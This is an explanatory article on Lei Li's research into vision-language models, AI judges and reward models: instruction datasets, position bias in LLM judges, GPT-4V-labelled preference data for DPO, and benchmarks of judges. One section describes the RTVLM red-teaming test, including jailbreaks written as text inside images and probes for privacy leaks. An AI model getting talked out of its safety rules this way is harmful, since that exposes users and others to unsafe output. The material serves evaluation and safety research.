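# Lei Li (University of Hong Kong) on evaluating and aligning vision-language reward models

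## Lei Li's career and first work on instruction data and AI judges, to 2023

Lei Li is a computer scientist at the University of Hong Kong (HKU) who works on vision-language models (VLMs), language models that take images as well as text as input and answer in text. Developers increasingly train these models on other models' judgments. One model writes several answers, a second picks the best, and the first is trained on those picks. If the second model misjudges the answers, the first learns its mistakes. Some of Li's papers, nearly all of which are joint work, use models' judgments to build training data, and others test how reliable those judgments are.

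Li earned a bachelor's degree in software engineering at Xidian University (2016–2020) and a master's in computational linguistics at Peking University (2020–2023) under Xu Sun. Several of Li's early papers are about distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. According to Li's web page, Li began a PhD at HKU in September 2023, supervised by Lingpeng Kong and Qi Liu. Li was also an intern at Reka AI, a developer of multimodal models, from July 2023 to December 2024. Li's CV also lists a position on Xiaomi's LLM Core Team from January 2025 and co-leading the development of its MiMo-VL model.

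Li was still a doctoral student in January 2026, according to *4 HK students among 15 honored by Tencent for outstanding AI research* (Zhou, 2026). The latest affiliation on record is from August 2026, when *Semantic Head Specialization Guides Hybrid ViT Attention for Multimodal LLMs* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) listed Li at both HKU and Xiaomi.

The computer-science bibliography dblp distinguishes some fifty people named Lei Li and lists this researcher as *Lei Li 0039*. *Lei Li 0005* is a Carnegie Mellon professor who also works on language technology. Two people named Lei Li even co-wrote one paper, a survey of in-context learning listed on the ACL Anthology's page for *Lei Li*.

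### How a model learns from verdicts

A VLM joins an image encoder to a language model. The encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a small connecting network converts these into the form the language model uses for words. Developers first train this network on pictures with captions. After this stage, the VLM can describe a picture but is poor at doing what a user asks.

Instruction tuning addresses that by training the model on instructions paired with good answers. For a photograph of a red bicycle leaning against a blue door, a training example might contain the photograph, the instruction "Answer the question about the image", the question "What colour is the door?" and the answer "The door is blue." Training adjusts the model so that each word of that answer becomes more probable, given the picture and the words before it.

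Here the model trains only on good answers, whereas a preference pair contains two answers to the same prompt, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). For the bicycle, the chosen answer could be "The door is blue" and the rejected one "The door is blue, and a cat is asleep on the step." The image shows no cat, so the rejected answer contains a hallucination, a statement about the image that the image does not support. Training on the pair makes the model less likely to produce it.

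A reward model turns many such pairs into a signal that works on new answers. It gives each answer a score, *r*. In the usual method, developers treat

1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected)))

as the probability that the chosen answer is the better one, and train the reward model to bring that probability close to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 give 73%; scores of 4 and 1 give 95%. The finished reward model can then score whatever the VLM writes, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

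A judge does similar work without special training. It is a general VLM that a developer prompts to compare or score answers (the papers on images call it a vision-language generative reward model). Its verdicts, known as AI feedback, can replace human labels on preference pairs. Developers can use these pairs to train a reward model or to train the answering model directly. If the judge scored the livelier answer about the bicycle higher, the model would learn to describe things that aren't in the image, such as a cat.

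### M³IT: forty datasets in one format

In early 2023, open VLMs did not have enough broad instruction data, let alone preference pairs. Li, Yin and colleagues (2023) released *M³IT* in June to supply more instruction data. They converted 40 existing research datasets into a single format, with 2.4 million instances and 400 handwritten instructions. InstructBLIP, the closest competitor in their comparison, used 28 datasets and about 1.6 million instances. M³IT's tasks range from captioning and classification to questions about documents, science diagrams and short videos, and some are in Chinese.

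Eight of the authors, all graduate students, did the annotation in four stages:

1. They read each dataset's paper, looked at examples and wrote ten different instructions for the task.
2. They put images and text into common fields. Where a question concerned one part of a picture, they drew a red rectangle on the picture itself, since image encoders resize their input and written coordinates would no longer fit. They also had ChatGPT rewrite short answers as full sentences. In the sample they gave ChatGPT, "Magellan" becomes a sentence about NASA sending the Magellan spacecraft to Venus in 1989.
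3. A different annotator reviewed ten examples from each split of each dataset. ChatGPT had failed to rewrite fewer than 3% of the answers they examined, and a simple template took care of those.
4. They translated seven key datasets by machine. No native speakers were available to check the output, so they kept only the 80 languages, out of 100, in which the translation system passed a threshold on a standard test.

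The translations cover only evaluation data and, at 424,000 instances, make up about a sixth of the collection. More than a third of the roughly 1.6 million training instances are captions from one source, MS COCO. Li and others reused the handwritten instructions in VLFeedback, the preference dataset they built next.

To test the data, Li and colleagues used it to train a model called Ying-VLM. They joined the image encoder of an existing model, BLIP-2, to Ziya-13B, a language model that handles both Chinese and English. They trained it first on captioned images, then tuned it on 27 of the 40 datasets and kept the other 13 for testing. On OK-VQA, which asks questions about pictures that can't be answered without outside knowledge, Ying-VLM scored 27.5, against 23.3 for MiniGPT4 and 7.1 for InstructBLIP. It also led on ViQuAE, a held-out set of questions about named people and places, with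 29.6 against 24.4 for MiniGPT4 and 7.3 for InstructBLIP. Scores rose as the number of training datasets increased from 0 to 27, and four instructions per task were enough for decent results.

### What the scores measured

All of these figures are ROUGE-L scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has *L* words, the answer has *m* and the reference has *n*, the usual score is 2*L*/(*m* + *n*), multiplied by 100.

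In one of the dataset's own examples, a wrong answer can outscore a right one. The example shows a photograph of F. Scott Fitzgerald and asks which of the author's books Baz Luhrmann planned to film. The reference answer is "Baz Luhrmann has planned a film adaptation of the book The Great Gatsby." The correct reply "The Great Gatsby" scores 37.5, while a copy of the reference sentence with the title changed to *This Side of Paradise* scores 74.1.

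ROUGE-L favours a model that has learned to answer in full sentences like ChatGPT's, and the effect is large enough to account for much of the gap to InstructBLIP, whose answers Li and colleagues describe as concise. A correct one-word answer scores 14.3 points against a thirteen-word reference, so a model that replied that way could get every question right and still score far below 27.5.

The other results fit this interpretation. MiniGPT4 scored three times as high as InstructBLIP on OK-VQA, although in the paper's examples it got one question wrong and answered others with generic descriptions of the picture. On video captioning, where any model would naturally write a sentence, Ying-VLM lost its lead, scoring 14.2 to InstructBLIP's 14.3. On iVQA, a set of questions about videos, Ying-VLM scored 23.5 and InstructBLIP 6.3.

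The comparison with MiniGPT4, which also gives long answers, is fairer. Ying-VLM leads it on OK-VQA by 4.2 points according to the paper's results table, or 3.2 according to its text. It is unknown how much of this lead comes from knowledge and how much from phrasing, because Li and colleagues report neither plain accuracy nor results for a version of Ying-VLM trained on the original short answers.

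They recognised that word overlap was a poor guide to the quality of a conversation, so they used GPT-4 as what they called a proxy for human evaluators. For 300 questions, GPT-4 received the question, the reference answer and two models' replies, and rated each reply out of ten. Ying-VLM beat MiniGPT4 on 55.6% of the questions and InstructBLIP on 65.5%. The result against InstructBLIP is much less lopsided than the word-overlap scores of 27.5 and 7.1, as one would expect if GPT-4 judged replies by their meaning and gave some credit for short correct answers.

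It was still an odd way to grade answers about pictures, because GPT-4 never saw the pictures. The prompt included this fact and an instruction to rely on the reference, so GPT-4 had no evidence for accurate details that the reference left out. Another criterion in the prompt was "naturalness", which again suits full sentences. But each comparison cost only about $20, and GPT-4 could at least recognise a right answer in different words. Such graders were clearly worth having, provided that their verdicts were stable.

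### Position bias

On 29 May 2023, days before M³IT came out, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) posted *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, with Li as second author. The paper presented evidence that a text-only judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. The researchers had GPT-4 and ChatGPT score pairs of answers from different models to the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, a common test of chatbots at the time. Then they swapped the two answers and had the models score them again. The conflict rate is the share of questions on which the swap changed the verdict.

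| Judge | Vicuna-13B against | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Conflict rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 tended to favour the first answer and ChatGPT the second. With ChatGPT as judge, changing the order alone could make Vicuna-13B, a small open chatbot, look far better or far worse than ChatGPT. The bias remained despite an instruction in the prompt not to let order affect the verdict. Swapping the answers often reversed GPT-4's verdict when their scores differed by a point or less, but the verdict mostly held when the gap was three or more. This is a problem for anyone building preference pairs, because two answers from good models will often be close.

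Wang and colleagues proposed three remedies. First, they asked the judge to explain its reasoning before giving scores, so that the explanation could influence them, and averaged several samples. The standard prompt had asked for the scores first. Second, they ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. Third, they sent the most doubtful cases to people. To find these, they computed the entropy of the win, tie and lose verdicts from all the runs on a question, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of runs that gave each verdict. Six identical verdicts give zero, while three wins and three losses give a high value, which sends the question to a human.

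Three authors labelled all 80 questions by hand, and their majority verdict was the answer key. GPT-4 with the standard prompt matched it on 52.7% of questions. Asking for the explanation first raised this to 56.5%, and averaging six samples raised it to 60.9%. Splitting the six samples evenly between the two answer orders raised it to 62.5%. Most of GPT-4's gain came from explaining first and sampling more, while swapping the order added 1.6 points, or little more than one question in 80. ChatGPT rose from 44.4% to 58.7%, with 3.1 points of that from the swap. Averaging both orders removes a systematic bias towards one model, which matters a lot when ranking models, but it doesn't help the judge decide which of two close answers is better.

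Human help took GPT-4 to 73.8%, slightly above the three annotators' individual average of 71.7%. This comparison overstates the method's benefit because the people who corrected the doubtful fifth of the questions also supplied the answer key, so those 16 answers were automatically marked right. Correcting them added about nine right answers, whereas correcting 16 questions picked at random would have added about six. The entropy measure does find hard cases, though the margin is thin on a sample this small. Li has continued to check AI judges against people in later work. *PersonaForge* (Lv, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which Li co-authored, uses an AI judge to score software agents and reports a correlation of 0.84 in its human validation.

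Other researchers reached the same finding almost at once. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (June 2023) found strong position bias in every judge it tested, as well as a preference for long answers. The study also gave the best argument for using AI judges anyway, which was that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other (as recounted in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, 2026). The 52.7% that Wang and colleagues measured came from a harder test that allowed ties as a third verdict and included many close contests.

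Position bias has persisted in models released since 2023, at least in small judges. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which is within the range of chance. The standard advice is still to randomise the order of the answers and average the results over both orders.

The early evidence on judging answers about images was more reassuring. By November 2023 researchers could use GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to judge such answers. *MLLM-Bench* (2023) showed it pairs of answers in both orders and found that 80.3% of its votes stayed the same, which the study took as support for using GPT-4V as a judge. But this test measures only consistency, so a judge that misreads the picture in the same way both times will pass.

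## VLFeedback, Silkie and RTVLM: learning from GPT-4V's judgements, 2023–2024

In December 2023 Li and colleagues began using GPT-4V's judgements as training data. They had GPT-4V score the answers of a dozen VLMs to about 80,000 prompts about images, then trained an open model, Silkie, to prefer the higher-scoring answers. They first described this work in *Silkie* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2023). *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) replaced that paper in October 2024, adding safety prompts and a larger check against human annotators.

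### Building the dataset

VLFeedback contains 82,385 instructions paired with 67,000 images. Just over half come from two collections, LLaVA and SVIT, whose creators had GPT models write questions from text descriptions of pictures. Others concern documents or medical images, or have misleading premises. The dataset also includes 2,127 instructions meant to provoke unsafe answers and 687 from M³IT.

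Twelve VLMs generated the answers, including GPT-4V, several versions of LLaVA, and Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model with 7 billion parameters. For each prompt, the researchers picked at least four models at random. GPT-4V then received the image, the instruction and four answers in a single request. It rated each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether the answer agrees with what the image shows) and ethical considerations, with a written reason for each score.

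Bundling everything into one request kept the price to about $0.004 per prompt, or $330 for the whole dataset. LLaVA-RLHF, an earlier dataset with human labels, cost about $0.50 per sample. Li and colleagues don't mention repeating the requests with the answers in a different order, which Li had helped propose in May as a remedy for position bias.

To form preference pairs, they averaged each answer's three scores and compared every two answers to the same prompt. They labelled the answer with the higher average as chosen and discarded ties. Four answers per prompt make six pairs, so the dataset could have had about 494,000 pairs. It has 399,400, which suggests that roughly a fifth of the comparisons were ties.

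Most answers to ordinary prompts scored close to 5 for ethics, so their ranking depended mainly on helpfulness and faithfulness. The scores for these two had nearly the same distribution. Li and colleagues suspected that an answer's apparent helpfulness was influencing its faithfulness rating.

GPT-4V also gave its own answers the highest average score, 4.70, against 3.95 for the runner-up, LLaVA-1.5-7B. It was the strongest of the twelve models, so it was likely to lead, but the researchers acknowledged that it might favour its own style and tendency towards detail. If the twelve models were sampled equally often, one pair in six would include a GPT-4V answer.

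### Direct preference optimization

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2023. The older method relies on a separate reward model. Developers train the VLM to earn high rewards from it without drifting too far from its starting point, which means maximising the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

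Here *x* is the prompt, including the image, *y* is an answer and *r* is its reward. The probability of that answer is π_θ(y | x) under the model being trained and π_ref(y | x) under a frozen copy of the original model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much π_θ differs from π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for this difference.

This problem has an exact solution. The best possible model, π\*, multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), then divides by a constant, Z(x), so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

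r(x, y) = β log [π\*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

(Both papers leave out the first logarithm, evidently by mistake, since their training objective includes it.) An answer's reward therefore depends on how much more probable it is under the best model than under the original.

DPO inserts this expression into the usual formula for the probability that the chosen answer is better, which depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so Z(x), which would be impractical to compute, cancels out. That leaves the quantity that DPO maximises, averaged over all the pairs:

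log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

The chosen answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ(z) stands for 1 / (1 + e^−z). Before training, both ratios equal 1 and σ is 0.5. If training makes the chosen answer a thousand times more probable and the rejected one a thousand times less probable, σ rises to 0.80 with β at 0.1. Making each word of a 30-word answer only 26% more probable is enough to produce a thousandfold increase.

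DPO doesn't need a reward model, so it takes little computing power. Each training run took less than 20 hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors. But the formula uses only the order of the two answers, not the size of the gap between their scores, and it gives pairs that GPT-4V ranked in the wrong order as much weight as any others.

### Silkie against simpler methods

Silkie beat Qwen-VL-Chat on all six of the main benchmarks. MME uses yes-or-no questions to test perception (such as recognising objects or reading text) and cognition (such as arithmetic or code). MMHal-Bench has 96 questions designed to draw out hallucinations, and text-only GPT-4 rates the replies with the help of a human-written answer. MM-Vet tests a mixture of skills, MathVista tests mathematical reasoning, and MMMU tests college-level subjects.

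| Training given to Qwen-VL-Chat | MME perception | MME cognition | MMHal-Bench | MM-Vet | MathVista | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1439.1 | 362.5 | 2.89 | 45.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| DPO on VLFeedback (Silkie) | 1539.6 | 397.1 | 3.02 | 49.9 | 42.5 | 37.4 |
| DPO, longest answer as best | 1333.5 | 343.6 | 2.73 | 46.8 | 37.4 | 34.2 |
| DPO, GPT-4V's answer as best | 1210.0 | 248.6 | 2.76 | 45.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 |
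| Imitation of GPT-4V's answers | 1582.5 | 333.6 | 3.30 | 50.7 | 38.9 | 34.3 |

Within MME, the clearest gains were in reading text, understanding artworks and reasoning about code. Basic skills such as recognising colours and positions improved less. The gain on MMHal-Bench was small, but answers also grew from 22.3 to 27.3 words on average, and longer answers usually contain more hallucinations. Two newer LLaVA models trained on the same data gained more on that test, about 0.3 points each.

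To check whether GPT-4V's scores were necessary, Li and colleagues also ran DPO with the longest answer always preferred and, separately, with GPT-4V's own answer always preferred. Both models scored below the untrained one on five of the six benchmarks. The model trained on GPT-4V's answers did especially badly on MME because it gave detailed replies to yes-or-no questions. So Silkie's improvement doesn't come merely from writing longer answers or imitating GPT-4V's style. How much the scores add is less certain, because the 2023 preprint gave the "GPT-4V as best" model 1460.9 on MME perception, slightly above the untrained model, while the 2024 paper reports 1210.0 without explaining the drop.

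The researchers also compared Silkie with a stronger baseline, Qwen-VL-Chat fine-tuned on GPT-4V's answers without rejected answers or scores. This model beat Silkie on MME perception, MM-Vet and MMHal-Bench, but scored below even the original Qwen-VL-Chat on the other three benchmarks. GPT-4V's answers were more useful than its judgements for describing pictures accurately, while DPO's advantage was in reasoning. *Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2025) later attributed most of DPO's success to the rejected answers, which plain fine-tuning doesn't use.

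Imitation worked less well on a different model, Muffin. *RLHF-V* (2024) reported that imitation cut Muffin's rate of hallucinated replies on MMHal-Bench from 68.8% to 62.5%, while training on human corrections cut it to 52.1%.

Li and colleagues compared GPT-4V's labels with the human labels on RLHF-V's 1,400 examples. They drew 1,400 prompts from VLFeedback, paired the highest-scored answer to each with the lowest-scored, and trained one model on each set. Training on GPT-4V's labels improved scores on MME perception and MM-Vet and left MME cognition and MMHal-Bench roughly unchanged. Training on the human labels reduced hallucination on MMHal-Bench but lowered scores on MME cognition and MM-Vet.

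The researchers concluded that AI labels brought more comprehensive improvements. This is true of the two datasets, but the comparison doesn't show whether AI or human annotators are better, because the prompts and answers also differed. RLHF-V's creators had set out to address only hallucination, and the human data did better on that.

Scale is a better argument for using GPT-4V. With a fifth of VLFeedback, the model scored 45.1 on MM-Vet, no better than before training. With the full dataset it scored 49.9, and results were still improving. At half a dollar a sample, a human-labelled set of the same size would have cost about $41,000.

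### How well GPT-4V agreed with people

This work depends on whether GPT-4V's labels are right. In 2023 Li and colleagues asked three people to compare answers under the same guidelines as GPT-4V, and on 100 random pairs GPT-4V agreed with them 83.1% of the time. A 2024 check of 200 pairs found 76% agreement, the same as between the human annotators. With samples this small, the drop could be due to chance. On 200 pairs of answers to the safety prompts, GPT-4V agreed with people 71% of the time, compared with 69% agreement between people. The researchers took the figures as strong evidence that GPT-4V was "a reliable proxy for human annotators".

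Matching the human rate is a reasonable standard when disagreements are matters of taste, but it is less reassuring if GPT-4V's disagreements are errors. The papers' appendices contain two cases in which every human annotator disagreed with GPT-4V.

One prompt asks whether there is an analog clock with a white frame on the wall. There is, and all the annotators preferred the answer that confirmed it and gave its location. GPT-4V scored the answers as follows:

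| Answer | Helpfulness | Ethics | Visual faithfulness | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no such clock | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.00 |
| There is one, on the right | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3.67 |

The false answer became the chosen one, so DPO on this pair makes the model more likely to deny that a plainly visible clock is there and less likely to report it. The visual faithfulness scores caused this mistake, though they were designed to catch such mistakes. The helpfulness scores didn't correct it, since GPT-4V gave full marks to two contradictory answers.

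The other case pairs a picture of cattle in a barn with a question about the main objects. One reply was a short sentence about a cow and a calf. The other was a rambling paragraph that called the picture black and white, described ear tags that the annotators considered hallucinated, and broke off mid-sentence. GPT-4V flagged the black-and-white error but not the ear tags. It gave the long reply an average score of 4.00 and the short one 2.33.

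A good agreement rate can conceal errors like these. The researchers sampled their pairs at random from twelve models whose average scores ranged from 2.35 to 4.70, so many of the comparisons must have been easy. The overall rate of 76% doesn't show how GPT-4V did on close pairs, or on pairs where the answer depended on a small detail of the image. Li and others later reused some of VLFeedback's pairs in VL-RewardBench, which was built to test performance on such harder cases.

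Li and colleagues acknowledged part of this. In 2024 the main limitation they listed was that GPT-4V might favour "verbose yet inaccurate responses", as it did with the cattle. They also thought averaging the three scores might not be the best way to combine them, and suggested trying other models as annotators. In 2023 the main limitation they named was a lack of safety data.

### RTVLM: a safety test for VLMs

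The safety prompts they added came from RTVLM, a test that Li, Li and colleagues introduced in *Red Teaming Visual Language Models* (2024). Mukai Li, also at HKU, was the first author and Lei Li the second. Red teaming means probing a model with inputs designed to make it fail. RTVLM has 10,200 samples in 12 subtasks, which cover four aspects:

- **Faithfulness:** whether misleading text or images lead the model to a wrong answer.
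- **Privacy:** whether it discloses or invents personal details about private individuals.
- **Safety:** how it handles hateful or criminal content, sensitive political and racial scenes, CAPTCHAs, and jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), which here appear as text inside an image.
- **Fairness:** whether the short résumés it writes for computer-generated faces vary with race or gender.

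GPT-4V graded the replies out of ten, except in the fairness tests. For those, the researchers used text-only GPT-4 so that any bias in how GPT-4V processes faces would not affect the grades.

GPT-4V, which was both the judge and one of the models tested, had the highest average score, 7.94. The ten open models' averages ranged from 4.08 for Fuyu-8B to 6.89 for LLaVA-v1.6-34B. Most of them did well with misleading text and much worse with misleading images. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, for example, scored 8.52 on the first and 4.54 on the second. GPT-4V had the same weakness, scoring 9.28 and 6.06.

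Preference training did not necessarily help. LLaVA-RLHF, trained with human feedback to reduce hallucination, averaged 5.39. The version before that training averaged 6.01 and scored higher on 11 of the 12 subtasks. Li and colleagues suggested that existing alignment data neglected this kind of test.

Fine-tuning LLaVA-v1.5-7B on GPT-4V's answers to 1,600 RTVLM prompts raised its score on a separate RTVLM test set from 6.27 to 6.88 and its MMHal-Bench score from 2.30 to 2.55. The training took about half an hour on one A100. The model's score on MMBench, a test of general ability, did not fall.

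### GPT-4V as both labeller and grader

Li and colleagues then tried DPO for safety. Training on the whole of VLFeedback made no clear difference to RTVLM scores, which they attributed to safety prompts making up only about 2.6% of the total. So they trained a separate model on the safety prompts alone. On the four RTVLM subtasks that these prompts came from, it averaged 7.19, up from 5.71 for Qwen-VL-Chat. More than half of the gain came from jailbreaks, where the score rose from 2.14 to 5.31. The MME perception score also rose slightly, from 1439.1 to 1450.9, so the safety training had not weakened the model's perception.

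But GPT-4V supplied the preference labels for this training and also graded the test. A model trained to match GPT-4V's preferences should score better when GPT-4V is the grader, even where those preferences are wrong. The fine-tuned LLaVA model has the same problem because it was trained on GPT-4V's own answers.

The main evidence for relying on GPT-4V's judgements is RTVLM's comparison with human grades. Two annotators graded eight models' replies to 100 samples, and the researchers counted two grades as agreeing if both were between 1 and 5 or both between 6 and 10. They reported Cohen's kappa, (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), which corrects the observed agreement *p* for the agreement *c* expected by chance. Across the eight models, kappa was 0.81 to 0.95 between people and GPT-4V, 0.72 to 0.92 between the two people, and 0.67 to 0.81 between people and text-only GPT-4.

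These figures are much better than VLFeedback's. Its 76% agreement rate corresponds to a kappa of only 0.52, if chance agreement on a pair of answers is 50%. One likely reason for the difference is that it's easier to see whether a model refused a dangerous request than to decide which of two descriptions is better.

The check supports GPT-4V as a judge of whether a reply is broadly safe, but not of small differences in score. On the 100 samples, people gave LLaVA-v1.5-7B an average of 7.35 and GPT-4V gave it 6.27, a difference of 1.08 points, which is larger than the 0.61 points the model gained from fine-tuning. People also rated the 7B model above the 13B version, while GPT-4V rated it below. The larger rise in the score on jailbreaks after DPO is more convincing, but Li and colleagues report human grades for the original Qwen-VL-Chat and none for the model after its safety training.

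## VL-RewardBench: how the test of judges was built and what it measured, 2024–2025

In November 2024, a month after the VLFeedback paper, Li and eleven co-authors released *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a test for judges made up of 1,250 preference pairs about images. For each pair, a judge receives the picture, the prompt and both answers, and must pick the answer that people marked as better. CVPR, a major computer-vision conference, named the paper a highlight in 2025, according to the project's website, *VLRewardBench* (2025).

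Other researchers had tested vision-language judges by checking their verdicts against GPT-4V's or by turning older academic tasks, such as captioning, into comparisons. Li and colleagues objected that AI labels carry the labeller's biases, such as a preference for machine-written answers or for a particular style. They also thought the older tasks were too simple to separate good judges from mediocre ones. They wanted a test with diverse prompts from real use, comparisons hard enough to expose the best judges' weaknesses, and objective labels.

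The objection to AI labels applies equally to VLFeedback, which several of the same researchers had defended by pointing to GPT-4V's agreement with people. They still cited that agreement with approval.

### From 100,000 pairs to 932

Most of the material came from five existing datasets. For general prompts, the researchers took 681 human-checked pairs from VLFeedback and 6,484 from WildVision, which collects users' votes through online demos. For hallucination, they took every pair in RLHF-V, which has human labels; RLAIF-V, which has AI labels; and POVID, whose rejected answers are good descriptions with errors inserted. The pool came to about 100,000 pairs, according to Li and colleagues' slides for *VL-RewardBench*.

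The researchers first filtered the answer pairs using four VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-1.6, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL. Each model judged every pair three times, with the answers in random order to limit position bias, and the researchers used its majority verdict. They kept the 3,785 pairs on which all four models chose the wrong answer.

Li and his colleagues assumed that a pair on which several small models all fail is hard for VLMs in general. The number of such pairs suggests a common cause, because if each of the four judges had erred independently on a third of the pairs, all four would have missed only about 1,200 of the 100,000. A test built from pairs that the best models of 2024 got wrong might soon have been out of date, and one model's failures may reflect its own quirks.

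But a wrong label could also be the common cause, so three authors, all graduate students, checked the pairs, spending about 65 seconds on each. Two more authors then reviewed the pairs that were left. They removed pairs in which the rejected answer was better, both answers were wrong, or two correct answers differed only in style. They also removed blurry images and questions that needed specialist knowledge. About a quarter of the pairs remained, 932 in all.

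Losses on this scale are a known drawback of the method. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues filtered text-only test sets in a similar way and found that this favours examples on which human annotators disagree. Bad items are common in image datasets anyway. In *DatBench* (2026), the company DatologyAI reported discarding up to 42% of the examples in one existing benchmark because of wrong labels, ambiguity or unreadable images.

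The annotators saw the original label on their screen and were told in the guidelines that the judge had chosen the other answer. Seeing a label first can make people more likely to accept it, although these annotators were clearly willing to discard pairs.

In some of the annotated pairs, the choice depends on a single word, such as whether five or six cows are eating grass. Others pair a cautious answer with a vivid one. For example, one prompt asks for a thorough description of a picture and the landmark in it. The chosen answer describes a river at night with boats and lanterns, and guesses that the place is popular with tourists. The rejected answer identifies Hoi An in Vietnam and its "iconic Japanese Bridge", which the annotators marked as something the picture doesn't show.

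### The reasoning pairs

For reasoning, the researchers started with 3,114 questions that came with correct answers but no preference pairs. Of these, 1,568 came from *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a set of college-level exam questions with up to ten options each, and 1,546 from MathVerse, which contains mathematics problems with diagrams. GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the questions and showed their working. The researchers paired two answers only if the longer had less than 10% more words than the shorter, which produced 1,204 pairs.

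GPT-4o then received the correct answer along with each pair and drafted a label with reasons. People checked the drafts and kept 318 pairs. They preferred the correct answer if only one was correct, and the one with more complete and logical reasoning if both were.

That last rule is hard to reconcile with the requirement for objective labels. In an example from the annotation screen, two answers both correctly identify a map as Mackinder's Heartland–Rimland model, a theory of geopolitics. GPT-4o rated the second higher because it added a remark about the region's strategic importance. The guidelines allowed annotators to consult GPT-4o's verdict in such cases, which may have given GPT-4o a small advantage when it was later tested.

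| Category | Pairs | Sources | How the researchers found candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 183 | VLFeedback, WildVision | Four small judges all chose wrongly |
| Hallucination | 749 | RLHF-V, RLAIF-V, POVID | Four small judges all chose wrongly |
| Reasoning | 318 | MMMU-Pro, MathVerse | Stronger models wrote answers of similar length |

Across the benchmark, the chosen answers are about as long as the rejected ones, so a judge can't do well by always picking the longer answer.

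On a sample of 100 pairs, Cohen's kappa between annotators averaged 0.70 and ranged from 0.56 to 0.90. With chance agreement at 50%, the average means two annotators agreed on 85% of the pairs, compared with 76% for VLFeedback. The remaining disagreement leaves some doubt about individual labels.

In *Multimodal RewardBench*, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) listed VL-RewardBench among the datasets that lacked expert labels and high annotator agreement. For their own test, they hired specialists at $250 an hour. The criticism about expertise is fair, since graduate students labelled VL-RewardBench, but the pairs they removed included those that needed specialist knowledge.

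### Scores in 2024

Li and colleagues tested 16 models as judges, from open ones with about 4 billion parameters to the leading commercial systems of the time. Each model judged every pair of answers five times, with the answers in random order, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They prompted the models to give an explanation before the verdict, as Wang, Li and colleagues had recommended in 2023. Because hallucination pairs make up 60% of the benchmark, the researchers recommended the macro average, which gives the three categories equal weight.

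Gemini-1.5-Pro had the highest macro average, 62.5%, followed by GPT-4o with 62.4%. Llama-3.2-90B led the open models with 53.9%. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 43.0% and Qwen2-VL-7B 33.9%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4o's overall accuracy, which does not weight the categories equally, is 65.4% in the abstract but 65.8% in the results table.

Small differences between these scores mean little. The 183 general pairs determine a third of the macro average, so the choice of pairs alone makes the average uncertain by about three points either way. GPT-4o-mini's score also ranged from 43.2% to 47.8% when the researchers changed the settings that control randomness in its output.

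### Why many judges did worse than guessing

The researchers selected the general and hallucination pairs because small VLMs got them wrong. Other VLMs tend to make the same mistakes, so a small VLM can get fewer than half of these pairs right. Random guessing would still get half right, because nobody can select pairs in advance that it will get wrong.

Qwen2-VL-7B was one of the four filters, so it would have scored zero in both categories if it had given the same verdicts again. It scored 31.6% on general pairs and 19.1% on hallucination, presumably because some of its original verdicts were nearly random and changed the second time.

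To check that the filtering caused the low scores, Li and colleagues also tested several judges on pairs drawn at random from the same five datasets, in the same proportions as in the benchmark:

| Judge | Random pairs | Filtered pairs (mean of general and hallucination) | Reasoning pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.5% | 25.3% | 51.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 66.6% | 26.2% | 57.1% |
| InternVL2-8B | 67.3% | 38.3% | 59.0% |
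| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 95.2% | 61.6% | about 64% |

Gemini-1.5-Flash, a cheaper model, scored 96.0% on the random pairs and 53.7% on the filtered ones. The two Gemini models were 8 points apart on the filtered pairs, but the random pairs didn't separate them. The small judges did no worse than guessing on the reasoning pairs, which hadn't gone through the filter.

The filter may also have put some judges at an unfair disadvantage. Phang and colleagues found that such filtering hurts models most when they share a base model with the filter, and that it can change the rankings. InternVL2-8B, which wasn't used as a filter, matched Qwen2-VL-7B on random pairs but scored 22 points higher on hallucination, at 41.1%. Phi-3.5-Vision wasn't used as a filter either but scored only 22.4%, so filtering can't fully explain the gap.

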